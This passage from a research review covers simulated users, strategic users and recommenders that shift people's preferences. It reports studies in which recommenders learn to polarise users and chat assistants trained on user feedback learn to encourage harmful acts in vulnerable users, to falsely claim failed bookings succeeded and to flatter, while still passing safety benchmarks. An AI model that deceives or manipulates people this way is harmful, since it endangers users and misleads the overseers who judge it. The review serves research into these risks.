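| Suh and colleagues | imitate logged users | 283 people compared the assistants | people preferred it to the untrained version in 58% of choices |
| Gandhi and colleagues | make real replies more probable | two people judged 100 samples | not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | pass for a particular user | 360 people judged single replies | not tested |
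| Gul and colleagues | cover the task and pass for human | comparison with logged conversations only | not tested |
| Naous and colleagues | evaluate the assistant before each message | ratings compared with people's | tested, but marked by a language model |

Plain imitation of logged users is the only method in the table with evidence that people prefer the assistant it helps to train, though the newer simulators may well be better.

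### A procedure for using simulated users

The evidence supports using simulators to narrow down the candidates and people to confirm the choice. A team could proceed as follows.

1. Collect conversations with real users and divide them by user and by task. Use one part to build or improve the simulator and keep the other to check it. Otherwise the simulator may match people only on conversations it has already seen.

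2. Train on varied simulators, including at least one that has learned from real users' messages. Reserve a simulator based on a different model for testing, along with a different judge. If the score in training keeps rising while the score on the reserved simulator falls, stop and go back to an earlier version.

3. Have people try every leading version on a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and both easy and hard cases. Zhou and colleagues recommend a subset of this kind in place of repeating every simulated task. For each version, measure how far the simulator's result is from people's, and correct that version's score by the difference. In the example with versions A and B, the corrections are 5 and 22.5 points. A single average correction for both would have left the wrong version ahead.

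4. Check whether people rank the versions in the same order as the simulator. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between A and B, the team would need about 130 human conversations with each version. To tell a success rate of 70 per cent from one of 65, it would need about 1,400, or somewhat fewer if people try both versions on the same tasks. When the team can't afford that many, it should treat the versions as tied, however clearly the simulator separates them.

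5. Repeat the comparison after each substantial round of optimisation. Suh and colleagues point out that a simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant changes. A simulator that responded like a person to last month's assistant may not do so when the new one asks questions that no logged user ever had to answer.

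## Users who change their behaviour to steer the system

Suppose a user enjoys an occasional horror film but skips one tonight because they expect a click to fill their feed with horror for a week. The user has changed their behaviour, but not their tastes. The designers will nonetheless infer from the skip that the user dislikes the film, unless their behavioural model allows for this kind of planning.

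*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of user. A naive user responds to each recommendation with whatever action is best at that moment. A strategic user chooses actions partly for their effect on later recommendations, and accepts some immediate loss to get better ones. A naive user behaves the same way under every algorithm, while a strategic user's behaviour depends on how they think the algorithm works.

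The noisily rational user of the earlier sections also plans ahead, but treats the system's responses as fixed. For a strategic user, the state includes both the page on the screen and the system's current model of them.

### When strategic behaviour helps and when it misleads

In the model, the platform first commits to a rule for turning its beliefs about a user into recommendations. The user knows the rule and decides how to behave. The platform then makes recommendations, observes the responses and uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about which type of user this is, from a fixed list. Cen and colleagues judge a user's strategy by the recommendations it eventually leads to, however long that takes, so a platform that waited a month before using new data would not discourage strategic behaviour.

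In a simplified version of the main example from Cen and colleagues, a site has equal numbers of horror films and comedies. It sorts users into three types, who like horror, comedy or both. One user likes 80 per cent of the horror films and 50 per cent of the comedies. If this user clicks on everything they like, the site classifies them as liking both and shows an even mixture, and they click on 65 per cent of its recommendations. If they ignore all comedies, the site shows only horror and they click on 80 per cent. The user and the site both gain, because the user has worked around a list of types that was too crude. Cen and colleagues prove that strategic behaviour never lowers the platform's payoff if the platform's interests match the user's exactly and its algorithm stays the same.

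The log can mislead the designers when they use it to plan a change. Suppose they consider removing crude comedies, which are the half that this user dislikes. The log shows that the user never clicks on comedies, so the designers predict no effect. In fact, the user would like every remaining comedy, switch to clicking only on those, and click on 100 per cent of recommendations. A naive user's log would have shown which comedies they liked.

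Cen and colleagues prove that such predictions can have the wrong sign, so that designers reject a change that would have helped. This can happen even when the new algorithm is almost identical to the old one and the list of user types is detailed enough to describe nearly any behaviour. The reason is that a tiny change to the algorithm can make a strategic user switch to a very different strategy. If users are naive, designers can make the predictions as accurate as they like by using a more detailed list.

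A more detailed list of user types can also make results worse when users are strategic. The film fan gets a good feed because the site mistakes them for someone who likes only horror. If the designers add a type that matches the fan's clicks more closely but gets worse recommendations, the fan has to distort their behaviour further or give up. The proofs show that such cases exist for specially chosen user tastes, but not how common they are.

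### An experiment with a music player

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) takes the view that strategic users are uncommon and that most people pick what they prefer from what they are shown, perhaps with some random noise. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually.

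Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or replay them. The researchers told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. They asked the rest only to behave as they would on a service such as Spotify. The player in fact chose songs at random from the same pool for everyone, so differences in the songs could not explain differences in behaviour.

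| Comparison | Likes and dislikes | Skips within five seconds | Other clicks on the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised recommendations, against not promised | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |
| Told that likes matter, against told nothing | +2.9 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Told that listening time matters, against told nothing | −3.0 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

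People who had heard that likes and dislikes mattered used them 11.7 times on average, while those who had heard that listening time mattered used them 6.4 times. The ratio is 1.8, although the paper's abstract gives 1.9. A designer who treated likes as a direct measure of enjoyment would have concluded that the first group enjoyed the music more. People who expected recommendations also spent roughly a fifth less time on each song, apparently because they were sifting through songs to give more feedback.

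Participants might have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect. Cen and colleagues give three reasons why this cannot be the main explanation. Each participant saw only one version of the study's purpose, so they could hardly guess what the comparison was. People also changed behaviour that their instructions had not mentioned, such as using fewer likes after hearing about listening time. Finally, the promise of recommendations led to 5.6 extra fast skips among people under 35 but only 1.3 among older people, a difference that a shared wish to please the researchers would not explain.

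The first reason is the strongest. The second shows that people reasoned about the algorithm, but a participant who only wanted to be helpful could also have decided that likes were now useless. One result fits the strategic account poorly. If people followed the descriptions to get better recommendations, the descriptions should have had more effect on participants who expected recommendations, but Cen and colleagues found no significant difference. They suggest that people brought habits from real services, where likes seem the surest way to influence a feed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that behaviour depends on what people believe about the algorithm, and somewhat weaker evidence about their motives.

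When asked about other platforms, 47 per cent of participants described strategic behaviour, 28 per cent did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. Some browsed privately or kept several accounts. One participant had given a thumbs-up to a song they hated in order to hear similar bands. The percentages are rough because ChatGPT classified the answers, and the share it counted as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 points over ten attempts. The question also suggested examples. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports an online survey about TikTok in which nearly 60 per cent of respondents said they actively shaped their feeds, but this figure is also self-reported.

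A lab study can't show how much strategic behaviour distorts a real platform's logs. Platforms rarely explain their algorithms, so users have to guess how they work, and their guesses differ. People may also care less about a few songs than about news or job offers. The experiment measured only averages, so it can't be used to count how many people behaved strategically, and Cen and colleagues did not test whether behaving that way improved anyone's recommendations.

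### Acting more like a stereotype

Haupt and colleagues model a platform that serves some users badly even though its objective matches theirs. The platform first shows new users a varied selection, then uses what they watched to decide what to recommend. In the main example, a majority and a minority each have their own favourite kind of content, and both groups also like mainstream content. A new user who happens to watch only mainstream content looks to the platform like a member of the majority.

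Suppose minority users like 90 per cent of both mainstream and minority content, and later recommendations matter twice as much as the first selection. A minority user who watches everything they like gets 0.6 units of enjoyment from the first selection, but the platform misclassifies them as a majority user 19 per cent of the time, so their expected total is 2.05. If they skip all mainstream content, they get only 0.3 units from the first selection, but the platform always classifies them correctly and their total rises to 2.10. Minority users therefore skip mainstream content, even though they enjoy it as majority users do.

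Haupt and colleagues also conclude that minority users watch minority items they don't like in order to signal more clearly. This does not follow from the example as printed, because the stated rule already classifies anyone who skips mainstream and majority content as a minority user. But respondents to the survey did report such behaviour. One said they watched videos in the "correct" category to the end even when they weren't interested.

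Exaggeration harms the rest of the group, because the platform learns what the minority wants from people who all act more like a stereotype than they really are. The paper proves that, with two groups, each member would be at least as well off if nobody else in the group distorted their behaviour. In the example, both groups would even do better if the platform recommended mainstream content to everyone, since nobody would then have a reason to hide their preferences.

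However, honest behaviour does not always protect a minority. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), the platform explores little and simplifies its model of users' tastes, keeping only the patterns that explain most of the data. If everyone behaves honestly, majority users get their favourite items and minority users get popular items they do not like. The paper studies when minority users can correct this by acting together. The two papers differ mainly in what the platform already knows. Exaggeration is wasteful when the platform is telling known groups apart, but it may be the only way for a group the platform has not yet identified to be detected.

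### How far ahead a user has to look

Users who steer a feed give something up now for a later benefit, so impatient users may not bother. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how patient users must be to do it. The model borrows two decision-making systems from Kleinberg and colleagues. The deliberate system decides whether to open an item, and the impulsive one decides how long to stay. The platform maximises time spent.

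Take a music service that can play calm music, which is worth 2 to someone who is working, or a favourite singer, who is worth 1.8 because the songs are distracting. The singer holds the user's attention for twice as long, so the service prefers to play the singer. If the user refuses the singer once, the service recognises what kind of user this is and plays calm music from then on. The user gives up 1.8 now to gain 0.2 on every later item. With a discount factor γ per item, this is worthwhile if

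γ × 2/(1 − γ) > 1.8/(1 − γ),

which means that γ must be above 0.9. Shirali expresses this as an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of items the user takes into account. The horizon must exceed

r(b)/(r(b) − r(a)),

where r(a) is the reward from the tempting item and r(b) the reward from the better one. Here it is 10 items. A user with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time, and the log makes them look like someone who wants the singer.

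Users have to look furthest ahead to steer the system when the loss on each item is small. If the singer were worth only 1, a horizon of 2 would be enough. But small losses add up, and over 1,000 items the impatient user loses about 200 units to avoid a single sacrifice of 1.8.

Steering is easier when users can press a button that signals lack of interest at a small loss of reward, say 0.1. The user can now press it and still play the singer just under half the time, which is seldom enough for the service to earn less from the singer than from calm music. The user then gives up about 1 unit of reward in the first step instead of 1.8, and the required horizon falls from 10 items to 6. The loss from pressing the button helps make the signal credible, since users who are happy with the singer have no reason to accept it.

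The formula applies to users who are outnumbered by people with the opposite interest. If enough people share a user's taste, their readiness to refuse the tempting item makes the better one the default, and nobody has to give anything up. Shirali also assumes that the platform knows every type's strategy, so one refusal is enough. If the platform needed ten refusals before it changed course, users without a button would need a horizon of about 95 items. The paper has no data on real users' horizons, but it suggests that designers should count how many times a user has to refuse before the feed changes.

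### Retraining on behaviour that the system has influenced

Designers usually deal with changing behaviour by retraining the model on new data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses what happens when this is done repeatedly. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. Strategic users are one cause, because they respond to the system's predictions about them.

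The simplest case fits in one line. Let a user's true taste for a topic be 1, and suppose that designers estimate it from clicks, show more of the topic when the estimate is high, and then estimate again:

next estimate = 1 + e × current estimate.

The number e measures how strongly the system's belief affects the clicks. It is negative if users click less when they see too much of a topic, and positive if they click more, either to keep seeing it or because the system puts it first. The estimates below start from a system that shows none of the topic.

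| Round | e = −0.5 | e = 0.5 | e = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.50 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 1.88 | −0.49 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 1.94 | 1.59 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 1.97 | −0.90 |
| Long run | settles at 0.67 | settles at 2 | swings ever more widely |

When e is between −1 and 1, the estimates settle at 1/(1 − e), which equals the true taste only if e is 0. The model then predicts the next log perfectly, so designers who see a prediction of 2 and then observe 2 have no sign that the true taste is only 1.

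Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, and prove that retraining reaches one if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity, which limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. The loss, the measure of error that the designers minimise, has a curvature of at least γ (which is not a discount factor here), and β limits how quickly its slope can change. For squared error in the one-line example, γ and β are equal, so the condition requires e to be between −1 and 1. If any of the theorem's assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. For instance, if users click on everything while the estimate is below a half and on nothing once it reaches a half, the estimate alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

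A stable model may not be the most accurate one. Suppose the system predicts a click with probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.25θ because the prediction influences the user. Retraining settles at a prediction of 0.77, which matches the true probability at that point. A prediction of 0.9 raises the true probability to only 0.8, but its average squared error is lower (0.170 against 0.179) because it makes users' behaviour more predictable. An optimiser that took full account of its own influence could therefore learn to make people predictable, and neither its prediction nor the stable one would measure what is good for them.

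Li and colleagues assume that ISO's alternation between system and users converges, but Perdomo and colleagues' theorem gives little support for this. The theorem requires a loss with a single, clearly curved minimum, whereas several rewards often fit the same log equally well. A small penalty on large weights would supply the curvature. The theorem also requires users to respond only moderately to changes in the system, and ISO may change the system a great deal in one round. Even if ISO converges, it can meet its stopping rule as easily at 0.67 or 2 as at the true value of 1. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that learning algorithms with low regret reach a form of stability without the usual conditions, which makes stability weaker evidence that the reward is right.

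Hardt (2026) is more optimistic in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, which studies the same recursion and uses "stable signal" for the part of behaviour that does not depend on the model. Even when users respond strongly, designers can stabilise the estimates by penalising large ones, which amounts to dividing each new estimate by 1 + δ. With e = −1.2 and δ = 1, the estimates settle at 0.31 instead of oscillating. They are the wrong size, but they still put the topics in the right order if e is the same for every topic.

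If e differs between topics, the system can also rank them in the wrong order. Suppose users have a taste of 1 for celebrity news, with e = 0.5, and a taste of 1.2 for documentaries, with e = −0.5 because they ration their clicks on them. The estimates settle at 2 for celebrity news and 0.8 for documentaries, so the system ranks celebrity news first even though users prefer documentaries.

Hardt also shows how to undo the distortion. In the middle column of the table, the estimate rises by 0.5 and then by 0.25. The ratio of these changes gives e = 0.5, and subtracting half of the first estimate from the second gives the true taste, 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Designers can do this separately for each topic. They need estimates from before the system settles, because afterwards there are no changes to compare. Both e and the taste must also stay constant while the estimates are collected, which won't happen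 if users are still learning how the algorithm behaves. The calculation recovers only the part of the signal that doesn't depend on the model. That part includes the appeal of a misleading thumbnail if the thumbnail attracts clicks under every version of the model.

### Detecting and reducing strategic behaviour

A platform can look for strategic behaviour by repeating the music experiment on its own users. It shows each of two or more random groups a different true statement about how the system learns, such as "likes affect your feed" or "viewing time affects your feed". The recommendations have to stay the same during the test, or the groups will soon be responding to different content. If the groups behave differently, their behaviour depends partly on what they believe about the algorithm. Cen and colleagues were able to detect a difference of three in the number of likes and dislikes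 with about 220 people per group.

A second test is to promise a random group of users that their choices in one session will not affect later recommendations, and to keep the promise. If they watch more horror in that session than usual, they were probably holding back before. Haupt and colleagues propose a similar but permanent feature, an automatic incognito mode. The platform would announce that it ignores whether people watch content that nearly everyone likes. Minority users could then enjoy mainstream content without the platform mistaking them for majority users.

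Some platforms respond by switching to signals that users are less likely to control. Cen and colleagues warn in their theoretical paper that this starts a cycle in which users and platforms keep adapting to each other. When people learn that a platform records how long they pause over a post, they scroll differently and trust the platform less. The paper instead proposes removing the reason for strategic behaviour. It calls a platform trustworthy if users gain nothing by being strategic and if naive behaviour gives them at least some minimum benefit. The second condition matters because a platform that recommended only videos everybody hates would still meet the first.

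Cen and colleagues recommend letting people choose between several feeds and giving them an easy way to report that a feed is not serving them. A choice of feeds helps users who want different things in different moods and might otherwise keep a separate account for each. Haupt and colleagues also favour explicit feedback, because users can send it without giving up anything they enjoy, and suggest that platforms can take it at face value. The music experiment is evidence against taking it at face value, since people adjusted their likes more than any other signal. A control that lets users make a direct request about future content, such as "show me less of this", is harder to misread than a like, which can mean either "I enjoyed this" or "send me more".

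Few people use such controls, so designers will still depend mainly on ordinary behaviour. They can at least record what users had been told about the algorithm at the time of each session, and avoid pooling sessions from before and after an announcement. If the randomised groups behave alike, that rules out only strategic behaviour that a notice could have changed, since people who already have firm ideas about how a feed works may ignore the notice.

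## Systems that change what users want

Strategic users change their behaviour but not their tastes. A system can also change users' tastes, which is called a preference shift.

Suppose a feed can show a user science items, which are worth 1 each, or outrage items, which are worth 0.6. After five outrage items, the user comes to value them at 1.5 each. Over 20 items, science is worth 20 in total, while outrage is worth

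5 × 0.6 + 15 × 1.5 = 25.5

if each item counts for what it is worth to the user at the time. By the tastes the user started with, the 20 outrage items are worth only 12.

An optimiser that looks one item ahead would always choose science, but one that looks ten or more items ahead would choose outrage, because the later gains outweigh the 2 units lost on the first five items. The designers could estimate the user's reward correctly at every step and still end up with an outrage feed.

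ISO would not plan such a shift if its states described only the page on the screen, because the inferred reward would give outrage a single fixed value. If the states also recorded what the user had recently seen, the inferred reward for outrage would be 1.5 after five outrage items, and the optimiser would steer users to that state. ISO could also shift tastes by accident. If one version happened to show a lot of outrage, the next log would come from users who had learned to like outrage, and the designers would infer that the version had been right.

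### How a system learns to change its users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. Its users can change because different people use the service or because the same people come to want different things. The incentive to change users is hidden if the training procedure gives the system no way to detect it. Training a system only on its immediate reward usually hides the incentive, but a change to the training procedure can reveal it.

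Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the program half a point now but gains it a full point at the next step. Programs trained only on the current step's reward should never cooperate, and simple ones almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many programs in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, although each was still trained only on its immediate reward. Programs that happened to cooperate raised their own later scores, which made them more likely to be copied.

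A company that compares several rankings for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement selects in a similar way. In the example, a ranking that showed outrage by mistake would beat the science ranking by 25.5 to 20, even though neither ranking looks ahead.

Population-based training had a similar effect in a simulated news service. The simulated users were designed to become more interested in whatever topic the service put first, and to return more often if they liked what they saw. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple game but not in the news service.

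Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study recommenders that explicitly plan ahead. They say a recommender exploits user tampering when it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations did not affect later preferences. The outrage feed meets this definition because the optimiser would choose science if tastes were fixed.

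In their simulation, a recommender offers each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Users who see articles from the opposing side become more likely to click on articles from their own. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm spent roughly the first quarter of each session identifying the user's politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, which the user rarely clicked on, and in the second half it showed articles from the user's own side. It did the same with users who were not part of its training. It showed centrist articles to centrists, whom it could not polarise.

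Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation, citing field research on social media, so the experiment shows only that a standard algorithm can find and use such an effect. The algorithm also gained little from doing so, since a crude rule that recommended ten articles at random and then kept to the source with the best record so far earned a similar reward. Designers might therefore lose little engagement by ruling out tampering, but the algorithm learned to tamper every time they retrained it.

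### Predicting a shift before deployment

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers predict how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it. The designers train a neural network on logs to estimate each user's current preferences. Since nobody can observe those preferences, they train the network to predict the user's next choice, using an assumed model of how preferences lead to choices. To simulate the new recommender, they have the network predict a choice, add it to the user's history and predict again.

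The designers then need to decide which shifts are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues list a few "safe" shifts and treat large departures from them as suspect, without trying to define a good shift. One safe option is that preferences stay as they were, and another is that they change as they would have with a random feed, which stands in for having no recommender. The penalised recommender maximises the sum of three scores, which rate the chosen items by the user's current preferences, by their initial ones, and by those they would have had with a random feed.

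They tested the method on simulated users, with 10,000 logged sessions of ten choices each. The table shows how each recommender scored under these users' true preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
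| One step ahead, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Long horizon, no penalty, trained on the learned user model | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| Long horizon, penalty, trained on the learned user model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its choices scored slightly below zero on users' initial preferences. Adding the penalty reduced that engagement by 30 per cent. The penalised recommender's high sum is expected, because it was trained to maximise that sum. The more useful result is that it did almost as well when trained only on the learned user model as when trained on the simulated users themselves (15.52 against 16.05).

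The learned model was less reliable for warning of harm. It gave the unpenalised recommender trained on it a sum of 7.17, more than twice the true figure of 3.36. It still rated both long-horizon recommenders with a penalty above both without one, so designers could have used it to see that the penalty helped, but not to judge how much harm a recommender would do. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that recommenders would benefit from shifting preferences, by making users with certain preferences choose more predictably. The results therefore do not show how often real recommenders have such an incentive.

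A random feed can be a poor standard too. Suppose half the items in a random feed are outrage. The user in the example would see five of them within about ten items and acquire the taste anyway. Under the three-part score, the penalty would then only delay the shift, because the best feed of 20 items would be ten science items followed by ten outrage items, which scores 61.5, compared with 60 for all science.

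### Whose preferences should count

Designers who can predict every shift in a user's tastes still have to decide which tastes to serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process so that the user's reward function can change and the system can influence it. They compare eight objectives that a designer might give the system. The third column of the table applies each objective to a choice between 20 science items and 20 outrage items, assuming that the user's tastes would not have changed without the system.

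| Objective | How it judges the items | Choice in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | by the tastes of the moment | outrage (25.5 to 20) | rewards profitable shifts |
| Final reward | by the tastes at the end | outrage (30 to 20) | ignores what the user wanted before |
| Initial reward | by the tastes at the start | science (20 to 12) | can hold users to old tastes |
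| Natural shifts | by the tastes the user would have had without the system | science | gives no credit for helping users improve on those tastes |
| Constrained real-time | by the tastes of the moment, but tastes must change as they would have without the system | science | may leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | one step at a time | science | misses long-term harm and benefit |
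| Privileged reward | by tastes that someone has declared correct | depends on the declaration | someone has to justify it |
| ParetoUD | every possible version of the user must do at least as well as without the system | depends on the alternative | often permits only inaction |

Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come closest to optimising real-time reward, because users click according to what they want at the time. Chat assistants trained on people's judgements come closer to optimising final reward, because people judge a reply after it has affected them. An assistant can therefore get better judgements by flattering people or leaving out bad news.

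Optimising for initial reward, though it seems cautious, can sustain a user's taste for outrage that they would otherwise have outgrown. Regular retraining may not help, because the system will have kept the taste alive and the user will express it again. Serving people's initial wishes can also change what they want. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man most wants to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that followed his initial wishes would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it.

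Shortening the horizon isn't a complete remedy either. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases with one irreversible change of taste, that if the change raises the long-run average reward, optimising real-time reward over a long enough horizon favours it. In the example, the average rises from 1 to 1.5. But some harmful influence increases reward only over a short horizon. Clickbait gains a click now and loses the user's trust later, so a one-step optimiser will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not.

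Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which permits a feed only if every version of the user, with old tastes or new, rates it at least as highly as having no system. It then rules out any permitted feed that could be improved for one version without making another worse off. The science feed scores 20 by both the old and the new tastes, while the outrage feed scores 12 by the old and 30 by the new. If having no system is worth 0, both feeds pass and the rule allows either. If the user would otherwise have read science elsewhere, outrage fails because the old tastes rate it at 12 and science at 20. If the user would otherwise have read outrage, science fails because the new tastes rate it at 20 and outrage at 30.

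If the example used opera instead of outrage, the user would find opera dull at first and love it after five performances. The numbers would be the same, but many people would think the long-horizon optimiser had benefited the user. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point with their own example, in which a system turns someone into a conspiracy theorist. The same mathematics can describe influence that seems welcome or unwelcome, so a rule based only on the rewards cannot always distinguish them.

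### Chat assistants trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In most experiments, the assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been safety-trained. The same model also simulated the users and rated the replies, except in one task, where GPT-4o-mini rated them.

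Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In therapy-like conversations, users said they wanted to do things like take drugs or steal, and rated the assistant well if it supported them, so it learned to encourage them. When a booking tool failed, users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the assistant learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In political conversations, it learned to agree with even extreme opinions.

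Because not every user would reward an assistant for encouraging drug use, Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into a susceptible group, whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and a majority who gave good ratings only to good advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while treating the others appropriately. The result also held when the descriptions distinguished susceptible users by traits other than gullibility.

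Average ratings would not reveal this, since nearly all users are well served and the rest are pleased. Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal it either. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the assistant's scores were no different after training than before.

The researchers tried two main remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. They did improve the benchmark scores, which made the assistant look safer than it was. The second was to have another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best in every case. In the booking task, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users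 out of making them instead.

Letting the assistant reason in writing before answering did not help either. The assistant almost always justified the harmful reply, usually by appealing to the user's well-being.

The experiment is stronger evidence about manipulating feedback than about changing tastes. In most of the tasks, the assistant exploited what users already wanted or could not see. In one task it changed users' decisions by playing down the risks of actions such as trying a drug, but the researchers had designed that task so that users enjoyed the harmful action and rated the assistant better afterwards. They call this design unrealistic, but argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward bad advice, which is plausible. The conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful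 behaviour did not increase much.

### What feeds have done to people's attitudes

The evidence so far comes from simulated users. Experiments with people can show whether real preferences and attitudes change. None of the experiments below trained a system to change them, so they cannot show whether an optimiser would learn to do so.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They analysed users separately by the feed they had used before.

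Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 SD. It also moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, on an index of all the relevant questions. Among the 3,759 people who had started with the algorithm, switching it off did not change their political opinions. Neither switch had a significant effect on party identification, hostility between parties or well-being.

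Gauthier and colleagues trace part of this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. After seven weeks, 11.7 per cent of chronological users who moved to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had found through it, so its earlier recommendations still affected their chronological feed. Users who started on the chronological feed may also have differed from those who started on the algorithmic one, since they had turned down X's default.

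During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds and detected no change in political attitudes. But the algorithm may already have changed these users' attitudes in ways that removing it for a while did not reverse. Designers therefore can't find out what users would be like without a recommender just by switching it off for existing users.

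Reranking particular kinds of content can have effects that switching the whole algorithm did not. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) used a browser extension to re-sort people's feeds on X as they loaded. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary, moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down influenced how people felt about the two parties. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit and reported lower polarisation without a loss of engagement. Of the 17,095 people who installed their extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, so those who remained may have been unusually tolerant of an altered feed.

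### What chatbots have done to people's preferences

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or a chatbot, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. People rated the chatbot's support above a person's only if they had preferred the chatbot. But talking to it made people more willing to choose a chatbot next time, even if they had initially preferred a person.

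In a study of 981 people over 28 days, daily conversations with an AI shifted participants' preferences towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations became personal. Some of this shift may be learning rather than a change in taste, since someone who expected a chatbot to be useless and found it helpful has good reason to choose it again.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of a system's style. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters every other day with an agreeable, neutral or challenging AI, or did not use one. The table compares the agreeable AI with the neutral one.

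| Outcome | Difference (SD) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the AI for advice, relative to friends and family | 0.19 higher | yes |
| Satisfaction with social life | 0.20 lower | yes |
| Time spent with other people | 0.03 lower | no |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | no |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | no |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | no |

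People's attitudes to their relationships changed slightly, but the time they spent with others did not. The result for satisfaction with social life needs repeating because the measure was exploratory. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three styles without knowing which was which, and 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the agreeable one. If that preference holds in ordinary use, an optimiser that maximised return visits would make its assistant more agreeable, and people would come to rely on it somewhat more.

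*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) had people discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either took their side or did not. People whose AI took their side were less willing to repair the relationship. The experiment had no group without an AI, so it does not show whether consulting an ordinary chatbot is worse than consulting nobody.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include such a group. They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30 that included investing, sharing money and forecasting. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, and all of them made a final choice. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22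 SD closer together than they would have been without it. Conlon and Schwardmann had also asked 249 researchers to predict the effect, and 82 per cent expected the opposite.

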